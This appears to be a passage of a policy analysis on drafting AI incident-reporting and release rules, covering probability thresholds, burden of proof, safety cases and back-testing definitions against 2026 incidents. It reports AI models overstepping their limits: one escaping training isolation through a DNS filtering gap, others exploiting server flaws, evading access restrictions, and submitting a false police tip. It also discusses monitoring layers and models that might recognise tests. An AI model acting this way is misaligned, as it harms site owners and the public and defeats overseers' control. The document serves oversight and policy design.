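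The same dispute arose over AI in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, giving each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
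| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Critics say this method risks the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so adding stages pushes the answer down. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report, argued in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022) that disaster can happen in many ways and that many things must go right to avoid it.

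That reversal can change the answer. If safety depends on five independent precautions that each work 80% of the time, all five work only 33% of the time. If there are four independent routes to a disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 19%.

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The method still has a good defence. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them doesn't require the premises to be independent. Readers who disagree with the result can also see which premise to dispute. Nor does the method force a low answer, since six premises at 90% each give 53%. The critics' point about missing routes is harder to answer, because even careful estimates for the listed premises don't account for a route that isn't on the list.

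A drafter can reduce the problem by requiring the estimate to combine all the known routes to a harm. Richardson pointed out that the Fourth Circuit already requires this in deportation cases, where officials must add up the risk of torture from every source, allowing for overlap. If three independent sources each pose a 25% risk, the total is 58%, so an applicant can pass a 50% threshold that no single source would meet. It also helps to have someone estimate the chance of harm directly, without breaking it into stages, and explain any large gap between the two estimates.

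### Weak and self-serving estimates

Koessler and her colleagues warned that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. How much this matters depends on how burdensome the duty is. If each of the four elements in the first example could be anywhere from 60% to 80% likely, the probability that all four are met is between 13% and 41%. A report or an audit is justified throughout that range, but a shutdown is justified only near the top, so an official who relied on the estimate could easily make the wrong decision about a shutdown.

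A low threshold is also harder to manipulate. When each element must be more likely than not, a developer's lawyer can avoid a report by lowering the estimate for just one of them from 70% to 49%. With a 1% threshold for the whole case, the lawyer would have to lower that estimate to below 3%, which is much harder to defend afterwards.

The loss is easier to understate. If the lawyer claims that ignoring the danger would cause a loss of 3 instead of 100, the threshold for a report rises from 1% to 25%, and a danger with a 24% probability need not be reported. A developer may also count only its own losses, not the public's. The legislature should therefore fix the threshold itself, or at least the values of *L* and *C*, and leave the developer to estimate only *p*.

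### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If *L* is large enough, almost any account of how harm might occur can justify almost any precaution. When the loss is ten billion times the cost of acting, the threshold probability is about one in ten billion, which nobody can distinguish from zero. Precautions also carry remote risks of terrible harm, such as delaying a medicine that would have stopped an epidemic, so a regulator who takes every remote possibility seriously may find no safe choice.

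A minimum probability would stop this, but it would also exclude some unlikely but very large losses. A floor of 1 in 10,000 would exclude a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 million. The White House environmental council dropped its own proposed floor after similar objections. Its 1986 rule suggests a better filter for duties that cost little to meet: require a mechanism supported by credible science, but no specific probability. A numerical floor makes more sense for a shutdown, because a needless shutdown does much more harm.

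### Notice and the benzene decision

Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires. If the threshold is 1%, a developer may estimate a risk at 0.8% and an official may later estimate it at 1.2%.

The Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in its 1980 decision on benzene, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe. The Court struck down the new limit without a majority opinion. Four justices concluded that OSHA first had to show a significant risk at the old limit. For example, they said a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be.

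Those markers are a million times apart, so by themselves they gave employers little notice of which risks counted as significant. OSHA later made the rule more predictable by treating a 1 in 1,000 risk over a working lifetime as significant. The justices also let the agency make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. But OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, so the test set one threshold for the size of the risk and another for the probability that it existed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new chemical kills 1 in 100 exposed workers and a 70% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is 3 in 1,000, three times OSHA's marker, but the chemical would fail the test because it probably poses no risk. A drafter who wants to cover new hazards should apply a single threshold to the average risk, which already accounts for the chance that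 the chemical is harmless.

Meeting the requirement also took time. OSHA did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987, after estimating the deaths that the old limit would allow. This work could take longer for a hazard with no record.

For reporting duties, the legislature can avoid most of the uncertainty by weighing probability and harm once, before it passes the law. It could estimate the losses from events such as the theft of model weights or a model escaping its tests, and then list the events that justify a report. A developer would only have to recognise a listed event. If the legislature also published its estimates, a later legislature could correct the list when those estimates proved wrong. Shutdown orders are rarer and mistakes in them do more harm, so a regulator should weigh probability and harm case by case, after hearing from the developer.

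## Redrafting by moving the burden of proof

Someone still has to estimate the probability of harm before weighing it against the harm's severity, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence. A legislature can instead keep every element of a test and change who has to prove some of them. If nobody can tell whether one of those elements is met, the developer loses on it instead of the regulator.

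### From a presumption to a rule-out test

Suppose the regulator in the hospital example still has to prove the injury and its seriousness, but the statute moves the burden of proof on causation and recurrence.

The mildest change is a *rebuttable presumption*. Once the regulator has proved a serious injury, the decision-maker treats causation and recurrence as shown until the developer offers evidence against them. That is normally all a presumption does in American federal civil cases, so if the nurse testifies about overriding the rankings, the regulator has to prove causation.

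A *reversed burden* requires the developer to show that its system probably did not cause the injury. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer loses. Under a *rule-out test*, the duty applies unless the developer can exclude causation or recurrence with high confidence.

To compare these rules, suppose the regulator can prove each element in 80% of real cases, independently of the others. In those cases, the developer finds some contrary evidence on a presumed element half the time, wrongly disproves the element 5% of the time and wrongly rules it out 1% of the time. In the harmless cases, a patient was badly hurt, but the system did not cause the injury and the fault could not recur. In these cases, the developer finds contrary evidence on each presumed element 90% of the time, disproves it 70% of the time and rules it out 30% of the time. As before, a regulator who bears the burden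 wrongly proves each of these two elements in 10% of harmless cases.

| Rule for causation and recurrence | Real cases caught | Harmless cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator proves both | 41% | 0.6% |
| Rebuttable presumption | 52% | 2% |
| Reversed burden | 58% | 6% |
| Rule-out test | 63% | 31% |

Under the rebuttable presumption, for example, each presumed element holds in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of real cases, so the whole test catches 0.8² × 0.9² = 52%. None of the rules can catch more than 64%, because the regulator still has to prove the other two elements. On these figures, the reversed burden seems to offer the best trade-off, because a rule-out test catches only five more real cases in every hundred and makes false alarms about five times as common.

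Reversing the burden of proof improves detection most for new risks. In the earlier example, where novelty lowers the detection rates for two of the four elements from 90% to 60%, the ordinary test catches 29% of new cases and 66% of familiar ones. If those two elements are causation and recurrence, reversing the burden on them raises both figures to 73%, provided that novelty doesn't make it easier for the developer to disprove a real danger.

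A drafter should therefore move the burden of proof to the developer on elements for which the developer holds the evidence. Presuming the injury makes little sense, because the hospital can easily prove it and the developer may never have met the patient. In the United States, this technique belongs in civil and administrative rules rather than criminal ones, because the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime.

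A reporting duty needs one more safeguard because the developer decides whether its own rebuttal is good enough. The statute could require the developer to write down the rebuttal and keep the supporting evidence for the regulator to inspect.

### Accidents that speak for themselves

Courts have long drawn similar inferences. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell on a man walking past a warehouse. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong, but the judges thought that barrels don't fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless, so the flour dealer had to show otherwise. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". An American plaintiff who relies on it traditionally has to show that such accidents rarely happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury, and that the plaintiff did not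 contribute to it. In most states the jury may then infer negligence, but doesn't have to.

The rule is most useful to people who cannot see what happened. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The California Supreme Court called on everyone who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. A patient whom an AI system has ranked too low is in much the same position.

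The first condition is the difficult one for new technology because it depends on experience. Some American judges refused to apply the rule to early plane crashes because nobody knew how often aircraft crashed without anyone being at fault. Guessing is risky too. Suppose hospitals use a ranking system 100,000 times, 1,000 of them with careless settings, and it injures 2% of patients with careless settings and 0.1% with careful ones. That makes 20 injuries with careless settings and 99 with careful ones. Only 17% of all the injuries involve carelessness, even though injuries are rare when the settings are careful.

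### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. A person claiming compensation must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive specifies when courts must presume the defect or the causal link.

| What the court presumes | What the claimant has to establish |
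|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence, OR the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, OR an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective AND the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, AND what the court is to presume is likely |

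The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The last row matters most for a new hazard, because nobody yet knows what damage is typical of it. That presumption is itself a conjunctive test, with two conditions. Suppose claimants can prove a defect directly in 80% of the cases where one exists, and that in the other 20% courts find each condition met 80% of the time, independently. The presumption then applies in 64% of those remaining cases, which raises the share of real defects established from 80% to 93%. If the same happens with causation, the share of valid claims that succeed rises from 64% to 86%, assuming the damage is always provable.

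How much this helps claimants depends on the meaning of "likely", which the directive does not define. In countries where claimants already need only show that a fact is more probable than not, showing that a defect is likely may be the same as proving it. Claimants should gain more in Germany, where the judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true.

Once a claim is plausible, the defendant must also disclose the evidence it has, subject to protection for trade secrets. But the duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never kept logs does not breach it. A drafter can close that gap by requiring developers to keep logs and presuming that the element is met if they do not.

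The least helpful provision for novel risks is a defence that lets a company escape liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, so a developer that keeps updating its model can't rely only on what was unknown at launch. Member states may keep existing laws that remove the defence, and may remove it for further categories of product.

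Moving the burden of proof does not help in cases outside the directive's scope. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and the directive excludes damage to property or data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the July break-in, even with clear proof.

The new rules cover only products that reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. The 1985 directive still governs older products. Member states have until 9 December to bring their own laws into line, and no one will know for some time how readily judges use the presumptions.

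### Compensation for a lost chance

Reversing the burden of proof doesn't help a claimant whose injury would probably have happened anyway. Suppose prompt treatment preserves the use of an arm for 40 in 100 stroke patients, and late treatment does so for 15. If an AI system delays treatment for 100 patients, 85 lose the use of an arm, including 25 who would have kept it with prompt treatment. For any one of the 85, the chance that the delay made the difference is 25/85, or 29%. All 85 claims fail if the patients have to prove causation, and they also fail if the developer has to disprove it, because the developer can show that the delay probably made no difference.

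Some American courts solve this by treating the lost chance as the injury. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time and valued the full loss at $875,000. Massachusetts's highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of that sum. The House of Lords rejected this approach in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), where a late diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%.

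In the stroke example, the patients' chance fell by 25 percentage points, so each of the 85 would receive a quarter of the full compensation. Instead of paying nothing, the developer would pay the equivalent of about 21 full awards for the 25 arms lost because of its system.

The claimant still has the burden of proof, but now has to prove something that statistics about a group can establish. A drafter could likewise make the test whether an AI system materially raised the chance of harm, which would suit the case of the companion chatbot that changed the decisions of 2% of its users. A reporting rule would still need a threshold for how large an increase counts, because a report is either required or not, whereas a court can award a fraction of the damages.

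### Acting because a danger can't be ruled out

Some AI rules already put the burden of proof on developers. The AI Act does so by presuming that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk, and developers have adopted similar rules for themselves.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy called for these safeguards if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for previous models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model could give such help.

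This rule-out test was workable because some models could pass it and failing it did not stop a release. Anthropic ruled out the need for these safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day. For the larger model, which did not pass, Anthropic added filters against help with weapons and tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights. Customers could still use that model, so the safeguards would have done fairly little harm if they were unnecessary.

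OpenAI has acted on similar doubts. By December 2025 it was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's short Bloomberg report *OpenAI* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, "may meet" the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. By then the company had paused one form of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI could test its own model at any time, whereas before the 2016 reform of American chemicals law, the EPA often couldn't even order tests without preliminary evidence of risk.

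### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, based on evidence, that training is safe enough to continue. These would also put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's guidelines for them cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misbehaviour. The company conceded that safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

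OpenAI's November rules put part of this into practice. According to 日本時事新聞, a model moves from research to staff use, and then to public release, only after a review of the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. An internal advisory group may check each decision and a board committee oversees the process, so the developer has to prove safety, but only to bodies within the company.

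The safeguards form four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Because a harmful action has to get past all four, this argument is more robust than one that needs every layer to work.

An incident on 20 September tested the idea. A model in training used a misconfigured address system to get around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. One layer failed and another caught the failure, though slowly. OpenAI now says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

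### A test that nobody can pass

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how hard it is to meet a strict standard. Part of it argues that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. The argument rests on eight claims. If it needed all eight to be true, and each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that it held would be about 43%.

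That is too harsh, because some of the claims back each other up. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and another is that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm even if it had. If the chance of unnoticed misalignment is 5% and the chance of preventing the harm is 60%, the remaining risk is 2%. But the first of the eight claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that is wrong, several others lose much of their support, because a model that can hide what it does would also look harmless in tests.

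METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The review is good evidence that the report did not prove its case, but weaker evidence about whether anyone could have.

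A risk that is probably below a limit can still fail a test that requires more confidence. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The risk would pass a test that requires it only to be probably below 1 in 1,000, but fail one that requires 95% confidence that it is below that level.

METR has reached similarly split verdicts on the risk that AI will speed up research dangerously. It thought Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In November, with much more access to private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of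 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

More testing helps only up to a point. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million therefore takes 3 million clean tests. Even those mean little if the model can recognise a test, and Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that models may do so more often than it believes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a fifth of misaligned models would behave perfectly whenever anyone tested them. After any number of clean tests, the chance of misalignment is still at least

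(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 1%

Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote independently, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone relies on audits of safety cases.

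If Cotra is right, a statute that required developers to rule out loss of control would either effectively ban frontier models or become a formality. A vague standard would avoid a ban but is more likely to become a formality. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of certain dangerous models until their risks are "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI's leadership decides when that is. The company's later proposal for rules shared between developers is also vague. It would require them to show that their safeguards work before they pass each agreed limit, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold for the first check or how to pass it.

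A drafter can make the test passable by specifying in advance what evidence will be enough, even if that evidence leaves some doubt. The drafter can also let a developer rule out a danger by disproving any one thing it requires. For example, a model that can't write working attack code can't carry out a cyberattack, whatever its intentions. METR accepted that Anthropic's risk was low for roughly this reason, but the argument stops holding as models improve, so the statute should require a new argument for each more capable model.

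### Whether to accept blocked systems

A release test becomes conjunctive again when the developer must rule out several dangers. Suppose each danger requires three things, and the developer of a harmless model has a 60% chance of disproving each one, independently. It can rule out a single danger 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time. If it has to rule out eight dangers, it succeeds only 0.94⁸, or about 60%, of the time, so the test blocks roughly 40% of harmless models. The test would block fewer of them if one piece of evidence, such as proof that the model lacks an ability, ruled out several dangers at once.

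Those who would accept this drawback can argue that a wrongful refusal is easier to correct than a wrongful approval. The developer of a harmless model has every reason to come back with better evidence, so a wrongful refusal may last only months. A dangerous model may be impossible to recall once thieves have copied it. The test would also make developers pay for research into proving safety, much as drug companies pay for trials.

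Opponents can reply that a blocked model might have found a treatment or repaired vulnerable software, and that people meanwhile rely on older methods with dangers of their own. Nurses, for example, also rank stroke patients too low. Large companies can more easily afford to assemble the evidence than small ones, and a country that blocks its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI similarly argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

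A strict release test is much easier to defend for a small class of powerful models than for AI in general, because more is at stake. If the test delays 40 of every 100 harmless models, at a cost of $500 million each, it costs $20 billion. That is worth paying if the test also removes a 2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Such a risk is conceivable for the 100 most powerful models ever built, but not for 100 routine updates to a hospital's software.

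Partial release makes wrongful refusals less harmful. A regulator could let a developer that has not ruled out a danger supply the model to vetted users, under monitoring, while the developer gathers more evidence. OpenAI already restricts some of its strongest abilities in cybersecurity and biology to approved defenders and researchers, according to 日本時事新聞.

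## Testing a draft rule before it is adopted

Before voting on a draft, a legislature can apply its wording to incidents that have already happened. Investors do much the same when they run a trading strategy on past prices, and call it back-testing. For a reporting rule, the procedure has six steps:

1. Collect known incidents, near misses and harmless events.
2. Decide which of them the rule ought to catch, preferably with people who haven't seen the draft.
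3. Apply the draft to each one, using only what the developer knew by the reporting deadline.
4. For every miss, record which element excluded the case.
5. Ask whether the case would have passed with perfect evidence. If not, label it a scope exclusion. If so, and several elements were in doubt, label it compounding loss.
6. Redraft, then run all the cases again, including those the previous draft got right.

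Without harmless events in the test, a rule that required every event to be reported would score best. These events are easy to forget because they rarely make the news. Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria in a similar way. After applying the criteria to each incident, they also changed one fact at a time, such as the number of countries affected or whether the developer's data was available, to see when the result changed.

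### Two more incidents from 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on the live internet:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
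- using link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool that fetched web pages

Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that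 the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

The other incident occurred on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training contacted a public chatbot. The model was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It tried to reach a search engine directly and failed, then got out through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the escape.

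The automatic shutdown failed, so the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026) adds that OpenAI considered the incident less severe than earlier ones, that it would not restart the run, and that the training already penalised such escapes. The pause ended on 1 October. Later that month, OpenAI said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

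### Three definitions, eleven events

The table applies three definitions to eight incidents that a state would probably want to know about and three events that it could do without. The first definition is SB 53's present text. The second is the Institute for Law & AI's list of four events, without its catch-all: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting round its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. The third, loosely modelled on the World Health Organization's rule, requires a report if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:

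- Did the event do serious harm?
- Did the model act on an outside system without the owner's permission?
- Did the model get past a restriction?
- Could the same fault do serious harm next time?

A question mark shows that the answer is doubtful.

| Event | SB 53 | Event list | Two of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into an outside system during a test (January) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious packages on RubyGems (May) | No? | Yes? | Yes? |
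| Australian health portal (June) | No | Yes? | Yes |
| Hugging Face break-in (July) | No? | Yes | Yes |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police (July) | No | No | No? |
| Claude runs commands on an outside server | No | Yes? | Yes |
| Claude reaches data behind a token or fee | No | No? | Yes |
| OpenAI's model reaches a public chatbot (September) | No? | Yes | Yes |
| *Minor:* Claude uses link shorteners | No | Yes | Yes? |
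| *Harmless:* a model gets past its controls in a staged test but stays inside it | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Harmless:* a model tries a blocked address, gets an error and stops | No | No | No |

None of the eight incidents clearly falls under SB 53. The simpler branches exclude all eight from their scope because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. Three are doubtful under the deception branch because outsiders can't tell whether those models misled OpenAI. The police tip may also be excluded because it involved a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smallest, which may not be a frontier model.

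The event list clearly catches three of the eight, and would catch seven if all four doubtful entries counted. It misses the police tip because filling in a public form is hardly a cyberattack and the model did not bypass any control. Better logs would not change either answer. The Australian portal, the outside server and the data behind a token or fee are doubtful because it is unclear how minor an intrusion can be and still count as an "attack". RubyGems is doubtful because the facts are in dispute.

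The two-of-four rule clearly catches six incidents and probably a seventh, but the police tip shows a weakness in it. The tip did no serious harm and the model got past no restriction, so the rule covers the tip only if both remaining elements are met. The model must have acted without permission, although anyone may use the form, and a more convincing false tip must be capable of seriously misleading detectives. When two elements plainly fail, as here, the rule becomes an ordinary conjunctive test. An official who was 70% sure of each remaining element, and treated them as independent, would be only 49% sure of both. This miss is the only clear example of compounding loss among these incidents.

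The list and the two-of-four rule both flag the staged test, which could swamp a regulator, since developers run such tests all the time.

### Redrafting the list

Two changes to the event list would fix most of this. The drafter could exempt behaviour that stays inside a test, and replace "carries out an autonomous cyberattack" with "does something to an outside organisation's system that the organisation does not permit". When tested again, the revised list catches all eight incidents and flags only the link shorteners among the other events.

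The broader wording also needs to be tested against new harmless events. Many websites post a notice asking automated programs to stay away from certain pages. An AI assistant that ignores the notice does something the website does not permit, and assistants might do this millions of times a day, so the broader wording could produce a huge number of reports. A third version could cover a model that does any of three things without an organisation's permission: runs commands on its system, submits information to it or gets past an access block. This version would exclude ignored notices, because a notice does not block access, and would still cover all eight incidents.

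Link shorteners still trigger the rule unnecessarily. The drafter could exclude them by requiring the controls to be "significant", but a developer could use that word to avoid reporting something worse. Accepting a few short, unnecessary reports is probably better.

### What a perfect score is worth

Even if the eight incidents were a random sample of future ones, a rule that catches only 69% of incidents would catch all eight about 5% of the time (0.69⁸). A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 30%. Eight incidents are also too few to compare two rules whose scores differ by one or two. With only three minor or harmless events, the test can reveal a bad false alarm but can't estimate how often such alarms will occur.

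These incidents are also not a random sample, because they all involve two companies and are known because someone noticed them and made them public. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that even a developer with complete transcripts can overlook a case. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but missed the one from January. Anthropic found that one only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. That result is reassuring about Anthropic's record, but few regulators could repeat the search. Disclosure can also be delayed, as TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI held back news of that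 incident while dealing with the Hugging Face break-in.

A rule that closely fits past incidents may still fail on the next one. The wording that OpenAI proposed to California in August covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it applied only to conduct that could get past a third party's security controls. A month later, an OpenAI model reached a public chatbot by getting past only OpenAI's controls, so the proposed wording would not have covered that incident.

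A drafter can check for this before adopting a rule by writing it using only some of the incidents, such as those known by July, and then testing it on those that came to light later. If the rule does much worse on the later ones, its wording is too specific. It also helps to include a few incidents that resemble none of the others. In one of the cases that Gomez and colleagues used, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody could identify the operator or the model. Rewording a developer's duty to report won't produce a report when no developer knows that its model was involved, so a state also needs a way for victims to report.

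### Matching the trigger to the consequence

The three versions of the list assume that the only consequence is a short report. A regulator that could halt a product whenever a model submitted an unwanted form would need a much stricter test. The earlier threshold formula, *C* / (*C* + *L*), can be applied to a danger that would cause $1 billion of damage if it were real and ignored. If pausing a training run costs $2 million, the pause is justified when the danger is more than 0.2% likely. If withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on costs $200 million, the withdrawal is justified only when the danger is more than 17% likely.

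A statute could set these levels separately:

| Consequence | Trigger | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Short report | A listed event may have happened | The developer reports |
| Investigation | The model affected an outside system, or a safeguard failed for unknown reasons | The regulator may investigate |
| Pause in training or testing | The model may still be able to get out | The pause continues until the developer shows that the gap is closed |
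| Withdrawal from use | Continued use would probably do more harm than withdrawal | The model stays in use, under closer monitoring |

The false police tip would reach the first two levels, and the September incident would reach the first three. Nothing known about either would justify withdrawing a product, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout OpenAI's pause.

For the first level, Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, suggest reporting in phases. The developer would send a brief notice soon after discovering a severe incident and add the results of its investigation later. This reduces compounding loss, because the developer does not have to establish causation or severity before sending the first notice.

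OpenAI adopted a tiered rule for itself in August 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense because a pause is minor and easy to undo. In September the alert came promptly, but the run continued far beyond the limit because the shutdown mechanism failed. A reporting rule should therefore list the failure of a stop control as a separate event, since the stricter levels are useless without a working stop control.

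Financial regulators use measurable thresholds for similar purposes. Gomez and colleagues describe EU rules for banks and other financial firms, under which the criteria for a major computer incident include affecting more than 100,000 clients, lasting over 24 hours or costing more than €100,000. Such figures would help a regulator decide which AI failures to investigate first. They would be a poor trigger for the first report, because the September incident would have met none of the three.

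### What other industries do with near misses

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, a rule that covered only incidents causing serious injury would apply to fewer than 1% of them.

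Mandatory reporting in these industries generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. Aviation has the most admired voluntary system. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines and removes the senders' names. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

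NASA's aviation incident reporting scheme has been hard to copy. American railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and already withhold technical details. Removing names from reports would also do little to protect companies, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of the incident might identify the one involved. AI near misses that reach an outside system probably need a mandatory reporting rule, supplemented by voluntary reports from employees and users.

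Protecting those who report incidents matters under either kind of rule. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not demand the report as evidence. Wei and Heim warn that a system designed for learning rarely works well for punishment too, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. A statute can reduce that conflict by barring the state from using a prompt, honest report as evidence against the developer. The state could still penalise the developer for the incident if it proved the case by other means, and for failing to report.

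Companies also exploit vague definitions. When American regulators were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified.

### Keeping the rule up to date

A definition that passes its test in 2026 may fail by 2028, so the statute should specify who can change it and when. The legislature could let the agency that receives reports add or remove events by regulation, within a purpose fixed in the statute. An addition could take effect immediately for six months while the agency consults. Removing an event should take longer and require the agency to rerun the back-test, because companies that dislike a duty will lobby against it. The main objection is that developers would have to keep up with a changing definition, but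 limiting changes to a fixed date each year, except for urgent additions, would reduce that problem. The yearly review should include the definition of an incident, which SB 53's review leaves out.

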